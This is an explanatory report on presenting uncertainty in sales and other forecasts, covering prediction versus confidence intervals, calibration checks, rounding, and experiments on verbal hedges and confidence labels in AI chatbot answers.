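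According to Dietvorst and Bharti, this happens because the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 seems larger to people than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12. Suppose a planner's displeasure grows with the square root of the error. A system that always misses by 9 units causes her a displeasure of 3. Her own forecasts are exactly right half the time and miss by 20 the other half, so her average error is 10 units but her average displeasure is only about 2.2. She prefers her own forecasts because they are sometimes perfect, even though they are less accurate on average.

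These studies varied how unpredictable the task was and did not compare displays. Still, a planner who sees "60 to 140" can infer that the system's forecast is unlikely to be nearly right, and she may override it in the hope that her own guess will be closer. If so, a wide range would increase overrides in the weeks when she is least likely to beat the forecast by skill, unless she has information that the model lacks.

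Investors also sometimes prefer a single figure. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2020) found that consumers invested more in funds with a single figure for expected growth than in funds with a range, especially when the range was wide or included a loss. The single figure gave them more confidence. Telling them that growth was not guaranteed did not remove the preference, but showing them that actual growth had differed from earlier forecasts did. Investing less is not quite the same as challenging a number, though, since someone who accepts that a fund will return between −1% and 3% may reasonably keep some of her money in the bank.

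### Ranges and production decisions

Planners often use forecasts to choose a quantity. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, asked people how much of each product to make for the following week. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% range or a 95% range. In some cases each unit short cost twice as much as each unit left over, and in others the reverse. The ranges did not improve decisions, and people who saw them adjusted less appropriately to the unequal costs than people who saw only the point forecast. In theory the ranges should have helped, because the right adjustment depends on how uncertain demand is.

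The correct calculation shows why a range is harder to use than it looks. Making one more unit is worthwhile as long as the expected saving from avoiding a shortage exceeds the expected cost of a leftover. The planner should therefore raise production until the chance that it will be enough reaches

$$\frac{\text{cost per unit short}}{\text{cost per unit short} + \text{cost per unit left over}}$$

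If a unit short costs twice as much as a unit left over, the best production level has a 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds, chance of meeting demand. For the forecast of 100 with a 90% range of 85 to 115, that level is about 104, assuming demand follows a bell curve. If the costs are reversed, it is about 96. Both are much closer to the middle of the range than to its ends. Producing 115 units would be right only if a unit short cost 19 times as much as a unit left over.

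Few people could work this out from "85 to 115" alone. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving people a simple rule, and calculate that applying theirs to 85% ranges would lead to nearly optimal decisions. In this example, one rule that would work is to choose the number two-thirds of the way up the range when shortages cost twice as much. An 85% range would run from about 87 to 113, so this rule gives 104 or 105, very close to the right answer.

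Describing best and worst cases in words may not help either. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal report that people given such scenarios along with past demand made production decisions further from optimal than people given only past demand.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement may come from whether the best guess stayed on the screen. Gaertig and Simmons always kept it, so participants could adopt the same figure whether or not they saw a range. The investors chose between a figure and a range, and a range alone gives people no single figure to adopt. This explanation is plausible, but a proper test would compare the figure alone, the range alone and both together on the same task, which none of these studies did.

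The type of task is a weaker explanation. People may welcome a range for a football score, which everyone knows is uncertain, and dislike one for their insurance costs or savings. Gaertig and Simmons warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions. But participants were also more likely to follow advice about COVID-19 deaths when it gave a range, even though the subject was serious and they had good reason to want a definite answer.

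The amount of uncertainty probably explains more. Changing a 75% range to a 95% range widens it without making the forecast less certain, and in the survey-guessing study this did not affect how much people followed the forecast. The house-price and insurance experiments varied how uncertain the advice was, and people relied on it less as the uncertainty grew. These findings are compatible, because a moderate range may make a forecast slightly more credible, while a range that shows the forecaster knows very little may make it less credible.

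The studies also seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Gaertig and Simmons got similar results whether participants chose between two figures or revised their own, so that difference probably matters little. Whether a study measures reliance or the quality of decisions matters much more. In two experiments, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw well-calibrated information about an AI system's uncertainty than when they saw its prediction alone. Decisions can improve this way without any change in average reliance. The production experiment found no improvement, perhaps because its participants also had to work out what to do with the uncertainty.

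### Which format to show

For a planner who has to enter a number, the best default is a single figure shown with its range. She can enter the figure and use the range to see when her own estimate is unusual. This holds only if someone has checked earlier ranges against actual sales and found that sales fell within them about as often as they should. Adding ranges made even random forecasts more persuasive, so an untested range may make a bad forecast harder to challenge. How wide to make the range and how to keep people from misreading it are separate decisions.

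Showing both also doesn't solve the problem of the colleague who knows that a rival shop is closing. The display should let him enter 130 as easily as his co-worker enters 110. Requiring extra approval for any figure outside the range would discourage such overrides even more than the range already does. It would also let through every small, habitual adjustment inside the range, such as a planner adding 10 units each week for no good reason.

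A range alone makes sense when nothing supports one value within it over another. If two equally good models forecast 80 and 120, printing "100" would give users a figure that neither model supports. A range can also be enough when the decision depends on one end of it, as when a hospital needs to know how many beds it might need in a bad week. However, leaving out the single figure will not stop people from using the middle of the range. In the house-price experiments, even people whose initial estimates were inside the range moved some way, on average, towards its midpoint, which they had not been shown.

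A single figure is enough when no value in the range would change what the user does. For example, if a product comes only in pallets of 150, a planner will order one pallet whether she expects to sell 85 units or 115. A single figure is also better than a range somebody made up to look careful. If nobody knows how accurate the forecasts have been, the display should show that beside the figure.

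If the costs of ordering too much and too little are known, the system can also calculate an order for the planner. It could suggest ordering 104 units and show the forecast of 100, its range and the assumed costs alongside. She could then challenge the forecast because of the rival shop, or the costs because a shortage would lose a regular customer, without working out a new order by hand.

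## Setting the width of the range and saying what it covers

The stock planner's system could use the same sales records to show a range of 95 to 105 for average weekly demand, a range of 85 to 115 that has an 80% chance of containing next week's sales, or a range of 76 to 124 that has a 95% chance. All three could be correct. But people compare their own figures with the ends of a range, so whoever chooses the range partly decides which objections will look reasonable.

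### Building a range from past errors

A forecasting system that has run for a while has a record of its own mistakes, and a range can come straight from that record. For each past week, subtract the forecast from actual sales. Suppose the errors centre on zero, roughly follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 12 units. The margin on either side of the forecast is then 12 times a multiplier, which depends on how often the range should hold. The textbook page *Prediction intervals* lists the multipliers. Four of them give these ranges around a forecast of 100:

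| Chance promised | Multiplier | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 8 | 92 to 108 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 15 | 85 to 115 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 20 | 80 to 120 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 24 | 76 to 124 |

The 95% range is about 1.5 times as wide as the 80% range, so users who aren't shown the percentage can't tell whether a range is wide because it was set cautiously or because the forecast is uncertain.

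Sales errors often don't follow a bell curve, because a promotion can triple demand but nothing can push it below zero. An alternative called conformal prediction ranks past errors from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and takes the margin from that ranking. For an 80% range from *n* past errors, the margin is the error in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 104 past weeks, that is the 84th smallest error. If that error is 17 units, a forecast of 100 has a range of 83 to 117.

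*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why this works. If next week is the same sort of week as the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 105 places in a ranking of the old and new errors. So the chance that it will be no larger than the 84th smallest old error is at least 84 in 105, or 80%. The same argument gave the ten-in-twelve chance for the Red River outlooks.

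Ranking needs a reasonable number of errors. With 25 past weeks, the largest error on record sets the width of a 95% range, so one unusual week can determine it. With fewer than 19, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the formula gives no 95% range. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives an example with 247 cases, in which the 236th smallest error sets the margin, and warns that the ranges can become very wide when cases are few. Ignoring the signs of the errors also makes the margin the same on both sides. If most of the big misses are in one direction, it is better to rank the signed errors and cut off a tenth at each end.

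The errors must come from forecasts of weeks that were not used to build the model. A model fits the weeks used to build it better than it predicts new ones, and Chatfield (1998) gives this in *Prediction Intervals* as one reason calculated ranges tend to be too narrow. According to *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), ranges based on errors from the fitted data are approximately valid only with a large sample and an accurate model. *Probabilistic forecasting*, a software guide, repeats the forecaster Rob Hyndman's warning that ranges labelled 95% may cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes.

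The errors used to set the range should also come from forecasts with the same lead time, since a forecast for next month will usually miss by more than one for next week. The US National Hurricane Center does this for storm tracks, using a cone that encloses a series of circles, one for each lead time from 12 to 120 hours. According to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the official forecast errors from a five-year sample. For 2026 the Center used errors from 2021 to 2025, which made the Atlantic cone about 4–8% smaller than the year before. The cone covers only the path of the storm's centre, so a town outside it can still get wind and rain. The centre stays inside the cone only about two times in three, according to ABC11's *The cone of uncertainty; there are important changes this year*.

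No method based on past errors protects against a change in conditions. *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models* (2025) states that new cases must come from the same source as the old ones. Even then, the stated coverage applies only to all weeks taken together. If one week in ten has a promotion, an 80% range could contain the actual value in 86% of ordinary weeks but only 26% of promotion weeks. The planner will probably have her best objections in promotion weeks, so those weeks should have their own ranges as soon as there are enough of them.

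### Average demand and next week's sales

The commonest mistake is to show a confidence interval for an average where users need a prediction interval for a single outcome. Suppose the planner's system has 25 weeks of sales, averaging 100 with a standard deviation of 12, and forecasts next week with that average. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval:

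$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this formula, $\bar{x}$ is the average, *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of weeks, and *t* is a multiplier of about 2.06 for 25 weeks. The margin for the average is 2.06 × 12 / 5, or about 5 units. The margin for next week's sales is about 24 units, or 25 after allowing for error in estimating the average and the spread from 25 weeks.

If the display presents a 95% confidence interval of 95 to 105 as the 95% range for next week's sales, sales will fall inside it only about one week in three. More data makes this mistake worse because, as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) points out, quadrupling the data roughly halves the width of a confidence interval but hardly changes that of a prediction interval.

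Suppose she expects sales of 112. Her figure looks like a mistake if the range shown is "95 to 105", and she may well drop it or feel that she has to prove the system wrong. If the range is "76 to 124", her figure looks ordinary, as it should, because sales reach 112 about one week in six. With the narrow range, she may also conclude that the model has failed when sales later come in at 110, and start overriding forecasts that are fine.

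The narrow range is right for some decisions. If the firm is signing a year's contract for a fixed weekly delivery, it needs to know average demand. Someone who insists that the average is 112 disagrees with the records, and the wider range of 76 to 124 would make that disagreement look smaller than it is.

Experiments on medical and scientific results confirm that readers confuse uncertainty about an average with variation in individual outcomes. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people who saw 95% confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment and overestimated its effect more than people who saw 95% prediction intervals. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty, who could also significantly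 overestimate effects when they saw only the uncertainty about the average. Participants judged results more accurately when they also saw how much individual outcomes varied. Neither paper measured whether people challenged the numbers, but people have less reason to do so if they overestimate how predictable the outcomes are.

*A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a trial that finds an average benefit of 0.25, give or take 0.01. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.50, the treatment still harms 31% of the people who take it, which the narrow interval doesn't show. The paper recommends that researchers routinely report both intervals.

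A designer can't rely on an interval's name to tell what kind it is. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) bases the range around its growth forecasts on 20 years of past forecast errors and calls it a confidence interval, although it covers growth in a single year. It is safer to find out how the system calculates the range and write beside it what it covers: "Next week's sales in this shop. We expect 8 weeks in 10 to fall in this range."

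### Checking the coverage

Anyone with the sales records can test such a statement. If the display showed 80% ranges for the last 20 weeks, about 16 outcomes should have fallen inside them. If only 11 did, coverage was 55% and the ranges are probably too narrow, because sound 80% ranges would contain 11 or fewer outcomes only about one time in a hundred, assuming that one week's miss doesn't make the next more likely. A count of 14 would be much weaker evidence, because sound ranges would contain 14 or fewer about one time in five.

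The count also helps estimate how much to widen the ranges. On a bell curve, a 55% range extends 0.76 standard deviations either side of the mean. If a margin of 15 units caught 55% of outcomes, the standard deviation is probably nearer 20 than 12, and an 80% range needs a margin of about 25. This estimate is rough because 20 weeks of results are compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Ranking the 20 new errors by size and using the 17th smallest as the margin makes better use of the data. If all nine misses were above the range, the forecasts are too low, and raising them will help more than widening the range.

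Ranges can also be too wide. If an 80% range contained all 20 outcomes, it is probably too wide, because that would happen only about once in 90 tries if the range were accurate. With 95% ranges, containing all 20 would not be unusual, so it could take years of weekly sales to discover that the ranges were too wide. This is a good practical reason to use 80% for a weekly display, unless the decision depends on rare extremes.

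A team could easily meet a coverage target dishonestly. If it showed "0 to 1,000" in four weeks out of five and a very narrow range in the fifth, its coverage would be almost exactly 80%. Whoever runs the check should therefore also look at the average width of the ranges, and at separate coverage figures for promotion weeks and new products.

### How a bad range misdirects scrutiny

Suppose the right 80% range for next week's sales is 85 to 115 units. The planner expects to sell 112 because a local festival will bring in extra customers. If the display shows 95 to 105, her sound objection looks unreasonable, and her manager may ask why she thinks she knows better than the system. If it shows 40 to 160, her figure falls within the range, but so does the figure of a colleague who adds 30 units to every forecast out of habit, and nobody will ask him why.

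Bad ranges can also lead people to check the wrong forecasts. A planner with an hour to review 400 forecasts might sensibly start with those that have the widest ranges. But if the system gives every product a margin of 15%, canned soup looks as uncertain as ice cream, and she will spend as long on soup even though ice cream sales are harder to predict.

Users can't spot these faults from the display, so whoever holds the records has to check for them. A line such as "the actual figure fell within the range in 16 of the last 20 weeks" would let the planner judge how far to trust the ends of the range.

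### Why people like ranges that are too narrow

Producers have a reason to give narrow ranges, because users like them. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to rank estimates of the same quantity by preference. One question gave two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. After learning that the true number was 159, about 90% of participants chose 140 to 150 as the better estimate, although only 50 to 300 contained the true number.

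Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their model, people judge an error relative to the width of the range. If the truth is 159, they rate "130 to 132" as worse than "120 to 140", because it is narrower and misses by about as much. But they also mark down wide ranges, since "50 to 300" is of little use to someone who wants to know the number.

Preferring the narrow range in the United Nations question was more reasonable than it sounds. Its midpoint was 145, which is 14 below the true number, while the wide range's midpoint was 175, which is 16 above it. Anyone who treated each range as a rough best guess would have preferred the narrow one for its accuracy too. The result is good evidence that people can find a range too wide, but weaker evidence that they don't mind being misled.

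Forecasters also get credit for a narrow range immediately, but are blamed for a miss only later, if at all. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggest that this pushes people to give narrow ranges. They asked 43 people general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. Widening a planner's range of "95 to 105" by that factor gives 15 to 185, which is too wide to be worth giving.

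Such ranges are still useful. Within each person's answers, wider ranges went with larger errors (an average correlation of 0.76), and the typical error was about equal to the range's width. So a colleague's "95 to 105" is best read as "I'll probably be within 10 or so". Comparing two colleagues by the width of their ranges is riskier. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower ranges included the true value less often, even though people included it more often on questions that drew narrower ranges.

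Feedback helps people who must set ranges by hand. *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004) found that forecasters were overconfident at first but improved significantly after seeing how their ranges had performed. They mostly learned to judge how noisy each series was, rather than widening every range. Without feedback, people often judge noise poorly. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), 350 business students adjusted their ranges too little for how random the data were.

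The temptation to give too narrow a range is strongest when people know least. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions. Those who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own standard of confidence allowed, apparently because an answer vague enough to meet that standard would have been useless. When they could say "don't know", some did that instead. A forecasting display could likewise show "don't know" for a product that has been on sale for a fortnight, instead of a range that someone has narrowed to look helpful.

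### The edge of a range as a pass mark

People's preference can reverse once they know the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and geologist B a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts fit roughly the same bell curve, centred on 5.5 km. Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, which was outside A's range and inside B's or on its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), they rated A 3.17 on average and B 6.06.

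Geologist A had said that the flood was as likely to fall outside the range as inside it. Most participants rated B as more certain than A, so they had noticed the percentages. But participants still marked A down when the flood fell outside the range.

In another of the five experiments, one forecast was that a flood would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5, and another was that it would reach 5 to 7 km, most likely 6. The flood reached 8 km. Students rated the first forecast as more correct because its range included the outcome, even though its best guess was further off. Stating the confidence levels made no difference. Skill with numbers didn't reduce the effect either, and numerate participants distinguished outcomes inside the range from those outside it more sharply than the others did.

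A range also stopped people from caring how close the outcome was to the middle of the range, as long as it fell inside. When a hydrologist predicted that a lake would rise 40 cm, students' ratings of the forecast fell steadily as the actual rise went from 40 to 70 cm. When a colleague predicted 20 to 60 cm, students rated the forecast about equally correct at 40, 50 and 60 cm, but much less correct at 70 cm. Their trust in the two hydrologists followed the same pattern.

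This seems to contradict the preference for 140 to 150, but Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, whereas Teigen and colleagues asked which was correct. Teigen and colleagues add that the wide ranges in the earlier work were also misleading. For example, the distance from Chicago to New York is 713 miles, and the choice was between 730 to 780 and 700 to 1,500. The middle of the wide range is nearly 400 miles too high.

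The experiments used invented forecasts with a single outcome each, and nobody had to decide whether to follow the next forecast. If planners react in the same way, a well-calibrated 80% range will look wrong to them about one week in five, and they may start to challenge the forecasts for that reason alone. The team behind the system could stop the complaints by moving to 99% ranges, but that would make the display less useful. Printing the percentage more prominently probably won't solve this, since it did little for geologist A. Showing the last 20 ranges with their outcomes might help more, because planners could see that a few misses are normal, but the experiments didn't test this.

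Softer wording such as "can" avoids a sharp cutoff at the end of the range, but it also makes the forecast impossible to check, because no outcome clearly counts as a miss. In the last experiment, students read that experts expected the lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, then filled in the number in a hydrologist's statement that it "can" rise by so many centimetres. Most wrote 60, and they still rated the statement as fairly accurate after a rise of 70 cm.

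### Rounding to match the range

The planner's system might calculate a forecast of 103.7 units with a margin of 15. The last digit is then meaningless, but it may still affect how people treat the number. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes an experiment by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which participants thought that people who gave more exact answers to geography questions were more confident. One example was "2,611 miles" rather than "2,600 miles", according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with suggestions from an audience, and they preferred advisers who said "$63" to those who said "$60".

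It is fair to infer that a person who gives a more precise estimate knows more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the people who gave them were more confident. The same inference doesn't hold for software, which prints as many decimals as its programmer allowed, however accurate the number is.

Decimals can also make a number less believable. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, showed 3,422 people a made-up lifetime kidney cancer risk of about 2%, written with zero to three decimal places. Of those who saw "2%", 52% found it highly believable, compared with 42% to 45% of those who saw decimals. About ten minutes later, 93% of those who saw the whole number recalled it exactly, compared with 43% of those who saw three decimals.

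The findings may conflict because the numbers came from different sources. A person who says "$63" seems to have a reason for the 3, whereas people may expect a website to produce spurious digits. A risk of 2.133% may also just be hard to make sense of. None of these experiments used sales forecasts or counted overrides, so they don't show whether a planner would challenge 103.7 less often than 105. The case for rounding is better supported, because extra digits are harder to remember and make the forecast look more precise than it is.

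Too much rounding can reduce accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues replaced the exact probabilities in 888,328 forecasts of world events with coarse categories like those that intelligence analysts use. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

A workable rule is to round to the largest step in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on that is no more than a third of the margin of the 80% range. For a margin of 15.4 the step is 5, so 103.7 with a range of 88.3 to 119.1 becomes 105 with a range of 90 to 120. If the errors follow a bell curve, this rounding adds less than 1% to the forecast's typical error, and the rounded range in this example still covers about 79% of outcomes. The forecast for a steadier product with a margin of 4 would be rounded to whole units. The system should calculate with the unrounded numbers and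 round only what it displays.

A figure shown without a range is harder to round well. A commenter in the online discussion *confidence confusion* says that printing an estimate of 31.5% in full misleads readers about the forecaster's confidence, while rounding it to 30% misleads them about the best estimate. A range beside the figure conveys the uncertainty, so the digits don't have to. A planner who sees "105 (90 to 120)" is unlikely to argue about whether it should have been 104.

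## Choosing words, percentages or a graph

The planner's system can show the same uncertainty in several forms. Each leaves her to guess something different:

| Form | What she sees | What she has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | 100, with an 80% range of 85 to 115 | Whether earlier ranges held |
| Verbal caution | 100, but it could be somewhat higher or lower | How much higher or lower |
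| Confidence label | 100, high confidence | What counts as high |
| Percentage | 100, 80% confidence | What has an 80% chance of happening |
| Shaded band | A line at 100 with shading from 85 to 115 | The exact ends and the chance of landing between them |

If a system answers a yes-or-no question, "80% confidence" can mean an 80% chance that the answer is right, but for a sales forecast the percentage must refer to some margin around the forecast. With the forecast errors assumed earlier, the chance of selling exactly 100 units is only about 3%. Whoever designs the display picks the margin, so a team could raise the "confidence" on the screen from 50% to 95% just by choosing a wider one.

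Labels also depend on someone's choice of cutoff. If "high confidence" means a margin under 10 units, a product with a margin of 9 looks quite different from one with a margin of 11.

### A range or a verbal caution

The best evidence on ranges and verbal cautions comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, followed by a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

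In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people as 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caution. The small drop for the range could be due to chance.

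Pooling the four online experiments gave a clearer result. Showing the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal caution reduced it by 0.55, or very roughly 0.2 and 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The caution also reduced trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly changed it.

Readers also took the verbal caution to mean more uncertainty than the range did. The unemployment range extended only about 5% either side of the figure, while "somewhat higher or lower" could cover a much larger error. Someone who imagined an error of 20% had good reason to trust the number less. The experiments therefore show the effect of replacing a range with a vague sentence, but can't show that people dislike words as such.

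Single words did little to warn people that a number was uncertain. In the third and fourth experiments, people who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" did not see the number as more uncertain than people who read the number alone. A planner who sees "about 100" will probably treat it as exactly 100.

The third experiment, with 1,200 people, also compared ways of writing a range. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" after the figure did not detectably reduce trust, but replacing the figure with the range did, as did adding "±99,000" after the figure. The evidence against the plus-or-minus sign is weak, though, because the sign did not significantly reduce trust in the fourth experiment, which used a migration figure.

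These results may reassure a statistical office, but they should worry someone who wants users to challenge the right numbers. A range of 17,000 to 215,000 means unemployment may have barely fallen, yet readers trusted the figure about as much as they would have without the range. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change significantly affected how uncertain the number seemed, perhaps because few people know whether 142,000 is a wide range for unemployment. A planner who knows her product should find it easier to judge a range of 30 units.

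The BBC test ran on 15 October 2019 in an article reporting that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers saw only the new rate, others saw "an estimated 3.9%", and a third group saw that estimate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers shown the range rated the number as slightly more uncertain (3.56 on a seven-point scale, against 3.31). Their trust in the number, the statisticians and the journalist did not detectably change, even though the range included the old rate, so the reported rise might not have been real.

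The BBC test did not include an explicit verbal caution, so it can't confirm that the greater loss of trust such a caution caused in the laboratory also happens outside it. The readers who clicked through to the survey were also unusual. About three-quarters were men, and respondents already thought highly of the statisticians.

Three years later, the same research group repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal caution lowered it by 0.26. A second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Some participants also saw its range, 371 to 1,081. Although the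 top of the range was nearly three times the bottom, they rated the forecast no more uncertain than participants who saw only the 591 did.

None of these experiments measured how often people checked or overrode a number. Their results are consistent with the sports studies, where adding a range did not put people off a forecast.

### Hedges in an AI system's answers

Verbal cautions can change what people do as well as how they rate a number. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", for one group or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but", for the other.

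People who saw no hedges gave the same answer as the AI 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement fell to 77.6% and accuracy rose to 67.9%, but those changes could be due to chance.

The group shown "I'm not sure" and the group shown "It's not clear" did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When Kim and colleagues compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9% with "It's not clear" and from 79.5% to 73.4% with "I'm not sure", though the second drop was not significant. Designers have better evidence for hedging doubtful answers than for choosing one of these wordings over the other.

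Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 understood them roughly as a designer would want. They thought the AI had been unable to answer that question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that its makers wanted to avoid blame or make it seem human. People more often attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations when they read "I'm not sure", and to the evidence or the question when they read "It's not clear". Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of answers with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% of unhedged answers.

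The improvement in accuracy needs careful interpretation, because the experimenters placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Hedging helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so almost anything that made people check more would have helped them catch errors. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time, so the more successful hedge roughly made up for the accuracy people lost by using the AI.

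In an exploratory breakdown, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. If those figures held elsewhere and both kinds of mistake were equally serious, adding the hedge at random would help overall only if the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold would be about 43%. These are rough estimates, but putting "we're not sure" on every forecast from a fairly accurate system would probably cause more needless challenges than warranted ones.

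UC Irvine (2025) reported that adding uncertainty phrases to a language model's responses can help users judge their accuracy. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews earlier studies and lists effects of such phrases on trust, reliance, agreement and task performance.

General warnings have worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that users often accept wrong answers even though the major AI services warn them to double-check. A warning that appears on every answer gives users no reason to check one more than another. Their study looks at how finely a display should break down uncertainty.

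### Confidence labels and percentages

In October 2026, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, published a much larger comparison of displays. They showed 5,151 American users of AI chatbots a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one question, about caring for a plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of six displays:

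- no indicator at all
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, which was 85% for high confidence and 30% for low
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

The choice of display made little difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.66 with the percentage and 3.79 with the source icons, and no two displays differed reliably. Trust was slightly higher with the labels and the source icons than with the percentage, by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. In many comparisons, results with a display were no better or worse than results without one.

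The level of confidence mattered a little more. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap in ratings between correct and incorrect answers was about the same size.

The low-confidence rating is still surprisingly high, because an answer with a 30% chance of being right should be rated well below the midpoint of 3 on an accuracy scale. Participants may have judged the answer mainly by its content, or may not have taken the low confidence to mean it was probably wrong.

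Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on their trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. Whether the answer was right had a very large effect on trust, about 1.9 standard deviations. On average, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence (0.57 points against 0.41), though this may be partly because high confidence had raised their trust to begin with.

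A planner finds out every week whether the forecast was close, so her experience of its accuracy may soon matter more to her than the label. This experiment could not test that, because each participant saw only one answer.

This experiment measured only perceptions. Nobody had to accept the answer, look it up or act on a different one, so the experiment can't show that one label makes people challenge an answer more often than another does. With nothing at stake, people may also have paid less attention to the displays than they would at work.

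The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, who understood "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

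A planner who takes "80% confidence" to mean that someone has checked the forecast will leave it alone, but one who takes it to mean that one forecast in five is wrong may look for the bad ones. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but participants in the experiment initially trusted percentages least. Users' preference for a display is therefore a poor predictor of how they will respond to it.

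One interviewee suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which highlighting reduced overreliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more correct ones. A team that tests highlighting should count both the wrong answers people accept and the correct ones they reject.

### Shaded bands

A shaded band around a forecast line can show many weeks at once, but users have to know how to read it, and even experts in the task may not. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such a band with 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days.

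Every participant used three versions of the display. One showed only the forecast lines. Another added a shaded 95% prediction interval and a note explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The last also had a chart of the previous month's forecasts beside what had happened. Participants thought aloud as they worked and answered questions about particular days.

Participants had little trouble using the forecasts. When asked which days needed a change to the shift plan, they averaged 0.94 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones. But they averaged only 0.28 to 0.50 when asked on which days the forecast was most or least uncertain.

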